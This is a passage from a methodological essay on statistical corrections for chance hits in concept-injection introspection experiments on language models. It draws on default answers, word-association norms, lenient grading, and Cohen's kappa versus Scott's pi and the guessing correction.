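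In a study with hundreds of equally common targets, the correction is tiny. With 821 targets, it removes one in 821 of a listed word's default answers. If the grader is lenient, the share to subtract includes every target for which the grader would accept the word. For "apple", that would be four fruit-related targets, still only about 0.5% of the trials.

The formula also assumes that the model reads every concept equally often. If it doesn't, p(c) should be the target's share of the trials on which the model failed to read the concept. Nobody can observe that share directly, but with a long list of targets the difference is too small to matter.

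Partial readings, such as "cake" for "sugar", cause more error because the researcher will count them as defaults. The permutation test can reveal them. The researcher should separate trials with different layers and strengths, as in that test.

### Re-paired answers

Re-pairing skips the estimate of q and goes straight to the number of lucky matches. The researcher keeps all the answers, shuffles the targets among the trials, counts the matches and averages over many shuffles. This gives the chance agreement:

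Σ p(a) · [r · p(a) + (1 − r) · q(a)]

The bracket is the overall frequency of answer a, so it includes correct readings as well as defaults. A model that reads 20% of concepts and otherwise says "apple", which is never a target, has no lucky matches. Re-pairing would still give a lucky-match rate of 0.4% with 50 equally common targets and 5% with four, because two trials sometimes share a target. The method works well for long, balanced lists but overcorrects for short ones.

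Re-pairing has the advantage of working with any grader. The researcher can give the re-paired answers to the same language model that graded the real ones and see how often it accepts them. A lenient grader that accepts "animal" for "deer" will do so in both sets, so the chance agreement will include that leniency, which a count of exact words would miss.

Rubin and colleagues used a similar check on a probe they had trained to find the injected sentence. In a model with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. When they shuffled the labels, it was right 11.3% of the time, close to the one in nine expected from guessing. If re-pairing gives a rate well above what the answers' frequencies predict, the procedure is leaking the target.

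### Does the disturbance matter?

The table of neutral prompts is strong evidence for using the real question. The evidence for including the injection is weaker and comes mainly from Llama, whose "apple" answers don't appear when it simply names a word.

*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post on experiments with 14 open models, also gives reason to suspect that injection changes the defaults. It reports that injection tends to shrink the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no", whichever was higher. If injection has the same effect among nouns, it would flatten q and make rare defaults more common. The post does not establish whether the pattern extends beyond yes-or-no questions.

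Some models output "apple" even when nothing has been injected. Lindsey's Opus 4 variant did this in its false alarms, and Gemma 3 27B did it on "Trial 30".

An experiment on Llama could settle whether default answers can be measured without injection. A researcher would begin the model's answer with "yes" and collect the names it gives, once with nothing injected and once with random vectors injected. If "apple" is common only with the vectors, the disturbance favours it. If it is common both times, the question and the "yes" are responsible, and measuring without injection is enough. Without such a test, pooled wrong answers are the safest estimate, because they come from the conditions that need correcting.

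### How people pick a random number

Defaults are easier to judge for numbers than for words, because nobody knows how often an unbiased speaker would say "apple". Someone who picks a number from 1 to 10 without any preference should pick each one 10% of the time, so any departure from that is a default.

People's choices are far from uniform. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, recounts a study by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. When they pooled the answers with those from three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people had chosen 7. Kubovy and Psotka argued that people look for an answer that will seem spontaneous. They conjectured that 7 seems spontaneous because the other digits all have some obvious property: 0 and 1 are at the end of the range, 5 is in the middle, and the rest are even or multiples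 of 3.

Small changes in wording shifted these choices too. *Indicators of the human origin of numbers* (Grigoriev, 2024) reports that the share choosing 7 fell to 16.6% when the experimenters mentioned 7 as an example. Asking for the "first one-digit number" instead of the "first digit" raised the share choosing 1 from 2.2% to 18.0%, apparently because the phrase contains the word "one". A prompt about injected thoughts that gives "bread" as an example could likewise raise or lower the default rate of "bread", so the prompt used to measure q should include the example too.

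When people produce a sequence, each choice also depends on the ones before it. In one study that Grigoriev describes, 70% of participants wrote 25 digits without immediately repeating one, which would happen in about 8% of random sequences. People also tend to use every option before repeating any. If a language model does something similar, a hundred words from one conversation will look more varied than a hundred first answers from separate conversations. Ansari notes that models have given different results when asked for a batch of numbers than when asked for one at a time. Researchers should therefore start a new conversation for every draw.

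### Sampling numbers from models

The most direct way to find the numbers a model picks most often is to ask it for a number many times and count the answers. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) tested six models in seven languages, with three ranges and six temperatures, making 100 separate calls for each combination and 75,600 in total. The models overwhelmingly chose 3 from the range 1 to 5, and 7 from 1 to 10.

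The defaults varied with the language of the prompt. When picking a number from 1 to 10 at the highest temperature, Google's Gemini 2.0 chose 7 every time in English but only 34% of the time in Japanese. When the range was 1 to 5, its usual answer was 3 in most languages but 1 in Japanese. A researcher who measured q in English and then ran the experiment in Japanese would correct for the wrong number.

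A rate estimated from 100 calls is also imprecise. If a model gives a word twice in 100 calls, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the word's true rate runs from about 0.6% to 7%. Estimating a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 calls.

Estimating an average over many targets takes far fewer default answers than estimating the rate for a single word. Suppose a researcher uses 50 targets equally often, and 10 of 100 default answers are words on the target list. The chance that a default answer matches the target by luck is then 10% divided by 50, or 0.2%, with an interval from about 0.1% to 0.35%. That is precise enough to correct an overall identification rate, even though the estimates for single words are very rough.

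### Computing the distribution exactly

Ansari avoids sampling error by computing the probability of every possible answer. This requires access to the model's logits. He asked 18 families of open models for a random integer from 1 to N, with N ranging from 5 to 100, and calculated

P(n) = Σ over spellings v of [P(v₁) · P(v₂ given v₁) · …] · P(stop given v)

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the tokens that spell the number n, and every probability also depends on the prompt. The sum covers two spellings, with and without a space in front, because these are different tokens.

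The last factor is the probability that the model stops after writing the number. Without it, the probability of 1 would include the probability of longer numbers that start with 1, such as 17. Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time and begins with "1" half of the time, but then adds another digit nine times out of ten. The probability that it answers 1 is only 5%, and the other 45% belongs to the longer numbers.

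Adding up P(n) over all N numbers gives what Ansari calls the valid mass, the probability that the reply is a bare number in the range. Dividing each P(n) by the valid mass gives the distribution among valid answers. Ansari discards any result with a valid mass below 0.0001 as numerically meaningless, and requires at least 0.10 for his main comparisons. The base version of Mistral 7B shows why the stricter limit is needed. Its valid answers looked more evenly spread than those of any model he kept, but they made up only 2.7% of its replies.

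To check the method, Ansari drew 5,000 replies from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The computed valid mass was 0.150, compared with 0.144 in the sample. The computed share of the most common number was 57.9%, compared with 58.7% in the sample.

The same calculation would work for injected thoughts. After the written "yes", a researcher would score each word on the target list, count a full stop or the end of the reply as stopping, and add up the probabilities of each word's spellings. The valid mass would be low if the model continued with "the concept of bread" instead of "bread". Ending the written opening with "the word" and a quotation mark would make this less likely. The valid mass would also be low if most of the defaults were off the list, as "apple" is, but that would not be a problem. The researcher should then use P(c) itself as q(c), without dividing by the valid mass, since off-list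 answers are valid defaults too.

### Why the exact model and opening matter

Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which have had further training to follow requests and act as assistants. He measured how far each distribution was from uniform with the total variation distance,

½ · Σ |P(n) − 1/N|

where P(n) is the share among valid answers. This is the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. After tuning, all 15 models were further from uniform. The largest change was in gemma-3-4b, whose distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966 for numbers from 1 to 30. The maximum possible is 0.967, and the tuned model answered 17 almost every time.

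Base models don't follow chat instructions, so Ansari gave them two worked examples to continue, while the tuned models received a direct request. This difference in format complicates the comparison, but it seems unlikely to explain changes this large and consistent.

A base model's preferences don't predict those of its tuned version. The base version of gemma-3-4b chose 17 slightly less often than chance. Qwen3-1.7B changed in the opposite direction: its base version chose 17 most often, at 17.8%, while the tuned version chose 15 99.3% of the time and almost never chose 17. The tuned models did share some habits, such as avoiding multiples of 10, which the base models chose about as often as other numbers. Even so, a researcher can't take q from a related model or an earlier stage of training.

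Ansari's results also suggest that forcing the "yes" could change the default being measured. He tested the tuned models with and without a written opening, "Answer:". When Qwen3-1.7B picked a number from 1 to 30, its strong default was 15 with the opening and 12 without it, the latter with a probability of 80.7%. Anyone who uses a written opening to measure q should use the same opening in the real trials, or check that the two ways of asking give similar names.

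### Temperature and truncation

The defaults also depend on how the software picks tokens. It divides every logit by the temperature before converting the logits to probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens even more. Many experiments also discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

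Lederman and Mahowald used a temperature of 0.7, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8. At temperature 1, a model might say "apple" 60% of the time, "dog" 20%, "bread" 10%, and ten other words 1% each. At temperature 0.7, "apple" rises to 76% and "dog" falls to 16%. Together they pass the 80% limit, so top-p sampling discards every other word, including "bread", and the model says "apple" 83% of the time and "dog" 17%. These settings may have made Qwen's wrong answers look more uniform than they would under the model's own probabilities. Lindsey's repeated trials and the main experiments in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used a temperature of 1.

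For words of more than one token, the researcher has to apply the temperature at each token separately. Rescaling the whole word's probability gives the wrong result because the alternatives differ at each step. Ansari stores the logits and repeats the calculation for 29 combinations of settings without running the model again.

Truncation made little difference to most of his results at temperature 1, but it can make a distribution unstable. At temperature 0.7, Qwen3-0.6B gave some probability to all 30 numbers. A top-p of 0.95 kept only five of them on one computer and 11 on another, because tiny rounding differences changed which numbers fell inside the limit. If a listed word's q is exactly zero with truncation, the researcher should recalculate q without it before concluding that the model could never say that word by default.

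### Answers that never appear

Zeros are even more common with sampling. A word that doesn't appear in 100 draws could still have a true rate of up to about 3%. Setting its q to zero would mean treating every correct answer with that word as certain evidence of reading.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number λ to the count of every possible answer:

q(a) = (count of a + λ) / (number of draws + λ · number of possible answers)

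The choice of λ can greatly change the estimates. Suppose that a model says "apple" in 75 of 100 draws and that there are 1,000 possible answers. Adding λ = 1 to every count reduces the estimate for "apple" from 75% to 7%, because the added counts total 1,000 and the real ones only 100. With λ = 0.01, the estimate is 68%, and each unseen answer gets about 0.009%.

Good–Turing estimation puts the total probability of all unseen answers at roughly the share of draws that are words seen exactly once. If eight of the 100 draws are such words, the unseen answers should get about 8% between them. The rule doesn't determine how to divide this total among the unseen words. An even split is simplest, but it gives "xylophones" the same default rate as "dog".

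### Reasoning and closed models

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-0.6B has a 99.97% probability of starting with the token that opens its reasoning. The valid mass falls to about 6 in a quadrillion, so Ansari's method has nothing to measure. The true default distribution is then an average over all the reasoning the model might write, which is too much to enumerate. The only practical way to measure it is to let the model reason and count its final answers.

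Reasoning doesn't necessarily remove a default. Coronado-Blázquez tested a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which often reasoned for minutes before giving a single number. Its reasoning covered dice, dates, the digits of π and the lengths of random words, and sometimes went through about 40 numbers. Its answers were somewhat more varied than those of most other models in the study, but it still usually chose 3 when asked for a number from 1 to 5. Its final answer often differed from the number its reasoning had settled on. Lederman and Mahowald switched reasoning off for Qwen, so the wrong answers in their data can't supply a default distribution for the same model with reasoning on.

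Developers of closed models don't give outsiders the full logits or the activations, so an outside researcher can't enumerate answers or inject vectors. The researcher can write the opening of a reply only if the service allows it, but can still sample repeatedly with the real question. If the researcher knows the true state in some other way, they can also use pooled wrong answers and re-pairing.

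The samples should come from the same service that the experiment uses. Coronado-Blázquez found that Gemini gave different numbers in its consumer app than through its API. The app may have used a different model version or added its own instructions, and outsiders can't tell which.

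## Using word norms to describe defaults and score near misses

Psychologists have long studied which words come to people's minds. They publish the results as norms, which are tables showing how a large group of people responded to or rated each of thousands of words. Norms can help a researcher describe what a model's default answers have in common and decide when a wrong answer is close enough to the target to count as correct. They can't replace an estimate of q from the model's own output, because people and models differ in which words they tend to produce.

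### How researchers collect norms

In a free-association task, people see a cue word and respond with the first word it brings to mind. *The University of South Florida Word Association, Rhyme and Word Fragment Norms* describes a collection of these responses that Nelson, McEvoy and Schreiber began in 1973. More than 6,000 people responded to a total of 5,019 cues, with an average of 149 people per cue. For "book", 43% wrote "read" and 5.5% wrote "study".

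In the Small World of Words, an online project, participants give three responses to each cue. Its English norms cover more than 12,000 cues, with 100 people responding to each. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) adds 5,877 German cues, with at least 55 people responding to each.

Category norms come from a similar task, in which people list examples of a category such as fruit or animals. For rating norms, people place words on a scale. More than 4,000 people rated about 40,000 English words for concreteness, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). Valence norms record how pleasant people find a word, from 1 to 9. Word frequency is a count, often taken from film and television subtitles.

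Concreteness, which is easy to confuse with specificity, depends on how easily people can perceive the thing a word names. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) notes that people rate "animal" as concrete although it is a broad category, and "string theory" as abstract although it is a narrow one. The concreteness norms now also include 62,889 phrases, which is useful when a model's answer is longer than one word.

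### From associations to defaults

Free-association norms give the probability of a response to a particular cue, P(a given c). A default answer has no such cue. One way to approximate default answers is to pool the responses to all the cues:

m(a) = Σ w(c) · P(a given c)

The sum is over the cues, and w(c) is the weight of cue c, normally the same for every cue. A word with a high m(a) comes up often regardless of the cue.

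Aeschbach and colleagues pooled responses in this way for six languages. "Money" was in the top ten in all six languages, and "water", "food", "work" and "love" were in the top ten in most. The pooled German counts also predicted how quickly people recognise written words. Except among first-graders, they were better predictors than subtitle frequencies, with correlations of about .5 to .6. Pooling therefore seems to measure how readily a word comes to mind.

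But it would not have predicted Qwen's "apple" answers, since "apple" isn't in any of the six top-ten lists. "Dog", another common wrong answer, is among the ten most common first responses in English.

The choice of cues also affects the pooled counts. Nelson and colleagues say they had no well-designed plan for choosing theirs. They picked some as prompts for memory experiments, some to complete sets of associated words and some out of curiosity. The German project used frequent responses to earlier cues as new cues, so topics that people often mentioned got more cues, which probably raised the counts of words related to those topics.

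Suppose "apple" makes up 20% of the responses to each fruit cue and none of the responses to other cues. If 10 of 1,000 cues are fruits, "apple" will make up 0.2% of the pooled responses. If 50 are fruits, it will make up 1%, although nobody's associations have changed. A researcher can reduce this bias by giving each topic a fixed total weight, and should check how much m(a) changes under other reasonable weights.

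Weighting cannot turn the pooled counts into a true default distribution, because they describe how people respond to words in general. A question about injected thoughts is a single, unusual prompt that may have its own default answers.

### Can human norms stand in for a model's own?

In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) gave three open models 490 cues from the English Small World of Words. They asked for associations to each cue 100 times at each of four temperatures, to match the 100 people who had responded to it. They then measured diversity and typicality. Diversity is the number of different first responses to a cue. Typicality is the share of people who gave a response, in standard deviations above the average share for all human responses to that cue.

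| Respondent | Diversity, temperature 1 | Diversity, temperature 2 | Typicality, temperature 1 | Typicality, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.5 | 33.8 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 27.5 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.56 | 2.47 |

People gave an average of 38.4 different responses per cue, with a typicality of 1.67. Qwen usually gave only one response, usually a popular one. For "beach", 47% of people answered "sand", which was also the answer in 49% of Mistral's replies, 31% of Llama's and 100% of Qwen's. A prediction based on human norms would have been right about Qwen's most common answer here, but would have underestimated its probability by more than half.

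Raising the temperature doesn't make a model's responses vary in the way people's do. At temperature 2, Mistral's diversity was close to the human figure, but many of its responses were ones that few or no people gave. Qwen's diversity barely changed. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that larger models behave more like a single typical person, but with only three models, each from a different developer, the effect of size can't be separated from other differences. Typicality also varied far more between cues for Qwen than for people, so a researcher can't assume that Qwen's most common answer to a given cue is also common among people.

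Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, collected model associations on a much larger scale. They gave nearly all of the English cues to Mistral, Llama 3 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, 100 times each. Haiku produced 15,275 different responses, compared with 116,640 from people. They also compared the links between cues and responses, counting only links that occurred at least twice and joined words found in both the human and model data. Mistral and people shared only 23% of the links made by either, compared with 15% for Haiku and people and 13% for Llama 3 and people.

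These figures depend partly on how the experimenters ran the models. Abramski and colleagues did not report the temperature, and Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that it wasn't the default of 1. The prompt, which used the words "input" and "output" to show the format, also affected the answers. Mistral gave "input", "output" and "association" as responses much more often than people did. Most of these responses were unrelated to the cue and were default answers that came from the instructions. A researcher who pooled Mistral's responses to estimate its defaults would rank these words near the top, although a differently worded prompt might never produce them.

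Researchers can use human norms to guess which words a model might favour, for instance to avoid likely defaults when choosing targets, but they shouldn't take the probabilities from them. Model-generated norms are closer to what researchers need, but only if they come from the model being studied, and asking that model the real question is still better.

Ratings transfer more easily than associations because researchers use them to describe a word, not to predict who will say it. Models can also supply missing ratings. *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* (2025) reports that word familiarity ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o correlated with human ratings at .72 to .87, about as well as different sets of human ratings correlate with each other.

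### What the wrong answers have in common

Lederman and Mahowald used rating norms to compare the wrong answers in their injection experiment with the concepts they had injected. They also made the comparison without "apple", which is concrete and pleasant and so could have produced a difference on its own. Excluding it left 918 of Qwen's wrong answers.

The remaining answers had an average concreteness of 4.06, against 3.70 for the injected concepts, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.30). Average valence, or pleasantness, was 6.59 for the answers and 5.79 for the concepts (d = 0.56). If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a wrong answer would be more concrete than the injected concept about 60% of the time and more pleasant about two thirds of the time.

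Llama's 267 rated wrong answers showed the same pattern. Compared with the injected concepts, they were 0.28 points more concrete (d = 0.25) and 0.63 points more pleasant (d = 0.41). They were also more common words (d = 0.41).

Qwen's wrong answers should be compared with the concepts injected on the same trials, not with the whole list of 821. The concepts injected on those trials had an average valence of 5.79, compared with 5.51 for the whole list. Using the whole list would have raised the gap in valence from 0.80 to 1.08, partly because pleasant concepts were overrepresented among these trials.

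### Why a shift is only a symptom

Ordinary word association can also produce a shift towards concrete words, which Lederman and Mahowald take as further evidence that the models are guessing. Rodriguez and colleagues found that people and models both tend to respond to abstract cues with more concrete words. If injecting "justice" made a model say "judge", the answer would be more concrete than the target, yet it would clearly depend on the target.

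The size of the shift doesn't settle the matter either, because it is no larger than one would expect if Qwen were free-associating from the injected concepts. The average concreteness of Qwen's wrong answers is 1.10 times that of the injected concepts (4.06 against 3.70). In the association study, people's responses were on average 1.14 times as concrete as their cues, and the three models' responses were between 1.05 and 1.18 times as concrete. The comparison is rough, because the study's figures average the ratios of individual pairs and include cues that aren't nouns. Rodriguez and colleagues didn't study valence, so there is no similar comparison for the larger shift towards pleasant words.

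A correlation would be more informative than a difference in averages. In the association study, the concreteness of cues and responses correlated at .50. If wrong answers come only from defaults, their concreteness should be almost uncorrelated with that of the injected concepts. With 918 answers, even a correlation of .1 would be about three standard errors from zero if the trials were independent. The trials are not quite independent because the same concept appears at many layers and strengths, so a permutation test is safer here too.

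Comparing ratings helps when the error table is sparse, as Qwen's is without "apple", because it replaces hundreds of nearly empty columns with a single number for each answer. But it can miss some relationships. "Banana" and "hammer" are both very concrete, so a model that answered "banana" for "lemon" would look the same as one that answered "hammer".

Even if an average concreteness rating clearly showed that a model was giving default answers, it wouldn't provide the probability that a default answer matches the target, which is needed for a correction. Suppose one model always answers "bread" by default and another always answers "chair". Their wrong answers would be equally concrete, but if "bread" is a target and "chair" isn't, only the first model would get lucky hits.

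A model that favours concrete, pleasant and common words is most likely to be right by luck on targets of that kind, so researchers should report hit rates for them separately. Luck is a less likely explanation for some other successes. For example, Opus 4.1 did well with abstract nouns in Lindsey's experiment, but luck would have favoured concrete nouns if that model's defaults are like Qwen's.

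### What a lenient grader costs

Norms also help score near misses such as "cake" for "sugar". A lenient grader gives credit for these, but this gives default answers more chances to be marked correct.

Suppose that 70% of a model's default answers are "apple" and that "apple" isn't a target. There are 100 equally frequent targets, of which five are foods that the grader accepts "apple" for. The rest of the model's defaults never match anything. With exact matching, default answers never count as correct. With the lenient grader, the chance hit rate is

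0.70 × 5/100 = 3.5%

On the food targets alone, it is 70%.

The same calculation works for any grading rule. Let A(a, t) be 1 if the rule accepts answer a for target t and 0 otherwise, and let p(t) be the share of trials with that target. Then the chance hit rate for default answers is

Σ p(t) · q(a) · A(a, t)

summed over every pair of target and answer. Exact matching is the special case in which A is 1 only when the answer and the target are the same word.

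A lenient grader can add many hits but very little evidence. Suppose the model in this example is right on 8 of 400 trials with exact matching and on 24 with the lenient grader. The defaults would produce about 14 of those 24 hits by luck. That leaves ten, only two more than with exact matching, and the ten are less certain because the number of lucky hits varies between experiments.

Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that their lenient grader was sometimes too permissive. In the experiment where they stopped the injection before the reply, they searched for the word itself instead.

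How much this leniency inflated Qwen's score depends on which targets the grader accepted "apple" for. Qwen gave 3,542 wrong "apple" answers, a little over four per target. If the grader accepted "apple" only for the four fruit-related targets, it would have counted about 17 default answers as correct. If it accepted "apple" for all of the roughly 20 foods on the list, which include "bread", "pizza" and "butter", it would have counted nearly 90. Either number is probably a small share of the correct answers, since the experiment had 61,575 trials and Qwen named the concept on 1.3% to 13.9% of the coherent ones, depending on the layer. The leniency would matter more at the early layers, where "apple" was most common, and on a shorter list with many foods.

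### Building a rule from association norms

Free-association norms can replace a vague instruction with a definite rule, such as accepting any answer that at least 5% of people gave in response to the target. The trouble is that some responses are popular with almost every cue. A better rule also requires the target to make the response much more likely than usual:

P(a given t) / m(a)

Suppose 2% of people respond to "winner" with "money" and 2% with "trophy", but "money" makes up 1% of all pooled responses and "trophy" only 0.01%. "Money" is then 2 times as common in response to "winner" as it is overall, while "trophy" is 200 times as common, so "trophy" is much better evidence that someone was thinking of a winner. The logarithm of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information.

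Aeschbach and colleagues used word association norms to measure how closely words are related. Their best measure correlated with people's judgements of relatedness at .73 on average, compared with .52 and .49 for two language models trained on text. Similarity scores from such models are often used to grade near misses, but association norms may be a better choice where they cover the target words.

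The ratio is unreliable for rare responses because a single person's odd association can have an enormous ratio. More than half of the different responses in the German norms appeared only once. The rule should therefore also require that a minimum number of people gave the response.

Norms also reflect who took part. Nelson and colleagues note that students in Florida mostly responded to "apple" with "red" or "orange", and seldom with "tree" or "pie", perhaps because some had never seen an apple tree. A rule built from those responses might not count "pie" as a near miss for "apple". Since each person gave only one response to each word, the norms probably underestimate weaker associations.

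The ratio discounts only words that people favour. "Apple" isn't especially popular in human norms, so the rule would give it no special discount, even for a model that says it three quarters of the time. The researcher still has to measure how often the rule accepts the model's own defaults.

### Setting the rule in advance

A researcher who reads the answers first can easily find a reason to accept the promising ones. After seeing "concealment" for "secrecy", it seems natural to accept synonyms. After seeing "apple" for "bread", it may seem natural to accept foods. The following procedure keeps the answers from influencing the rule:

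1. Before collecting any answers, write down what counts as correct. For example, accept the target word, its plural and its synonyms, or use a fixed threshold in the association norms.
2. Test the rule on invented pairs, including likely defaults such as "apple" and "dog" paired with every target. If it accepts too many of them, tighten the rule or remove the targets that cause the problem.
3. Freeze the rule. If a language model applies it, keep the model version, instructions and temperature fixed too.
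4. After the experiment, re-pair the answers within each layer and strength. Mix the re-paired answers with the real ones and grade them all without marking which are which.
5. Report the hit rate and the re-paired rate for this rule and for exact matching.

The researcher can save work by grading each distinct pair of answer and target once. With 60 different answers and 100 targets, that is only 6,000 pairs. The researcher can then calculate the average grade over all possible re-pairings from these grades and how often each answer and target occurs, without grading thousands of shuffled sets. This works only if the grader sees the named concept and not the full reply, which may contain other words related to the target.

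Lenient grading worsens one weakness of re-pairing. If a model correctly reads "bread" and the researcher re-pairs that answer with "sugar", a lenient grader may accept the match, which then counts as a chance hit even though the answer came from a real reading. The more related targets the list contains, the more real readings the correction will remove. Choosing targets from widely separated topics reduces this problem and leaves fewer targets for which a default like "apple" could pass as a near miss.

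## Correcting identification rates over many trials

Once a researcher has a scoring rule and an estimate of the default answers, correcting a hit rate takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The usual methods all have the same form:

corrected rate = (hit rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

The numerator is how far the model beat chance, and the denominator is how far it could have beaten chance. The methods differ only in the chance rate they use, but a bad choice can make a model that reads none of its concepts appear to read a sixth of them.

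### Two ways to work out chance

Under the content-or-default model, a language model names target t correctly with probability r + (1 − r) · q(t). Let p(t) be the share of trials on which t is the target. If the model reads every concept equally often, its hit rate over all trials is

hit rate = r + (1 − r) · g, where g = Σ p(t) · q(t)

Here g is the hit rate that the defaults would produce on their own. Solving for r gives

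r = (hit rate − g) / (1 − g)

This is the general form with g as the chance rate. It needs a separate estimate of q.

The alternative is the chance agreement that re-pairing estimates by shuffling, which needs only the real trials. The researcher can also calculate it directly. Let s(c) be the share of all answers that name concept c. If answers had nothing to do with targets, a trial would have c as both its target and its answer with probability p(c) · s(c). Adding this up over all concepts gives

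chance agreement = Σ p(c) · s(c)

### What each coefficient takes as chance

Researchers originally developed these corrections to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, by Artstein and Poesio, compares three coefficients that differ only in how they calculate the agreement expected by chance. In an injection experiment, the researcher's targets replace one person's labels, and the language model's answers replace the other's.

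The classical correction for guessing, which examiners use for multiple-choice tests, assumes that anyone who doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any of the k options, so the chance rate is 1/k. Several researchers came up with it independently, so it is also known as S, the G-index and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient.

Scott's pi, from 1955, calculates its chance rate from the labels' actual frequencies instead of assuming an even spread. It pools both sets of labels into one distribution, squares each label's share and adds up the squares. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, keeps the two sets separate, multiplies each label's share in one set by its share in the other and adds up the products, so its chance rate is the chance agreement defined above.

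Pi and kappa differ little when two people have similar labeling habits. In Artstein and Poesio's example, two people label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information and agree on 70 of them. The guessing correction gives 0.40, pi gives 0.341 and kappa gives 0.348. The gap between pi and kappa is wider when one set of labels is a balanced list of targets and the other comes from a model that mostly outputs "apple".

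### A worked example

Suppose a researcher injects ten concepts equally often, and the model reads the concept on 20% of trials (r = 0.2). On the other trials, it says "apple" 70% of the time, "dog" 10%, and each of the other eight concepts 2.5%.

| Concept | Default rate, q | Hit rate when it is the target | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "apple" | 70% | 76% | 58% |
| "dog" | 10% | 28% | 10% |
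| Each of the other eight | 2.5% | 22% | 4% |

For "apple", the hit rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.76. It makes up 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.58 of all answers, because the model reads it correctly on a fifth of the trials where it is the target and outputs it by default on many others.

The overall hit rate is (0.76 + 0.28 + 8 × 0.22) / 10 = 0.28. Chance agreement is 0.1 × (0.58 + 0.10 + 8 × 0.04) = 0.10, so kappa is

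(0.28 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.20

which is the true value of r. The guessing correction gives 0.20 too, since one in ten is also 0.10. The two always agree when the targets are equally common and every answer is on the list, however lopsided the model's habits are.

Pi pools the researcher's and the model's labels. "Apple" makes up 34% of the pooled labels, and the chance rate rises to 16.5%, which gives a pi of 0.14. Pi assumes that the researcher and the model choose labels at the same rates, which is false here because the researcher chose each target equally often.

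Before correction, "apple" seems much easier to read than "bread", one of the other eight. Correcting each with its own default rate removes the difference:

"apple": (0.76 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.20

"bread": (0.22 − 0.025) / (1 − 0.025) = 0.20

But the "apple" estimate is far less reliable. With 100 trials for each concept, its standard error is 0.14, compared with 0.04 for "bread". It also depends heavily on q. If the researcher estimated q for "apple" at 65% instead of 70%, the corrected rate would be 0.31, and at 75% it would be 0.04. For "bread", an error of half a percentage point in q would change the corrected rate by only about 0.004. Strong defaults are therefore poor targets even when the researcher has measured their default rates.

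### When some targets are more common

Now suppose that the model reads nothing (r = 0), and that the researcher injects "apple" on 30% of trials, "dog" on 30% and each of the others on 5%. The defaults alone produce a hit rate of

0.30 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 8 × 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.25

The guessing correction subtracts only 0.1 and gives an estimate that the model read 17% of the concepts, while kappa subtracts the full 0.25 and gives zero.

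Here are the results of each correction, including what would happen if the model read 20% of the concepts with these uneven targets:

| Targets and true r | Hit rate | Guessing correction | Pi | Kappa | Correction with g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, r = 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Uneven, r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven, r = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

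Kappa is slightly off in the last row because, like re-pairing, it counts some real readings as chance. Writing T for Σ p(c)², the probability that two random trials share a target, kappa works out as

kappa = r · (1 − T) / (1 − r · T − (1 − r) · g)

This equals r when T and g are equal, as they are when the targets are equally common and every answer is on the list. Kappa is too high when g is larger than T, and too low when g is smaller. For example, if the default is off the list and the true r is 0.2, kappa is 0.18 with ten equally common targets but only 0.11 with two.

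### Objections to kappa

Critics object that kappa depends on how common the categories are. Suppose a model chooses between "apple" and "dog", and gets each right 90% of the time. If they are equally common targets, kappa is 0.80. If "apple" is the target on 95% of trials, the hit rate is still 90%, but kappa drops to 0.43, although the model is no worse at identifying either concept.

This objection is correct. The model in the example reads 80% of the concepts and otherwise picks evenly. But when "apple" is nearly always the target, correct readings make "apple" nearly always the answer, and kappa is calculated as if this came from a habit of answering "apple". Correcting with g, which is 0.5 here, gives 0.80 in both cases. A researcher who has measured q well should use g, at least when the targets are uneven.

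A low kappa can also be justified when raw agreement is high. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which 95% of utterances are statements. Two people who labeled utterances at random with these frequencies would agree on 90.5% of them, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance.

Another objection is to multiplying the shares. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, whose author devised a rival coefficient, argues that the product is a probability of agreement only if the two sets of ratings are independent, and otherwise has no particular meaning. This matters less in an injection experiment, because the researcher wants to know what would happen if answers didn't depend on targets, and drawing the targets at random guarantees independence whenever the model reads nothing. Kappa is therefore a good test of whether r is above zero, but a less reliable measure of how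 large r is.

Researchers also disagree about whether to use kappa or pi. Artstein and Poesio note that the two can fall on different sides of 0.67, a common threshold for acceptable agreement. The argument for pi is good when the aim is to check that annotators are interchangeable, but it doesn't apply here because nobody expects a list of targets and a model's answers to be interchangeable.

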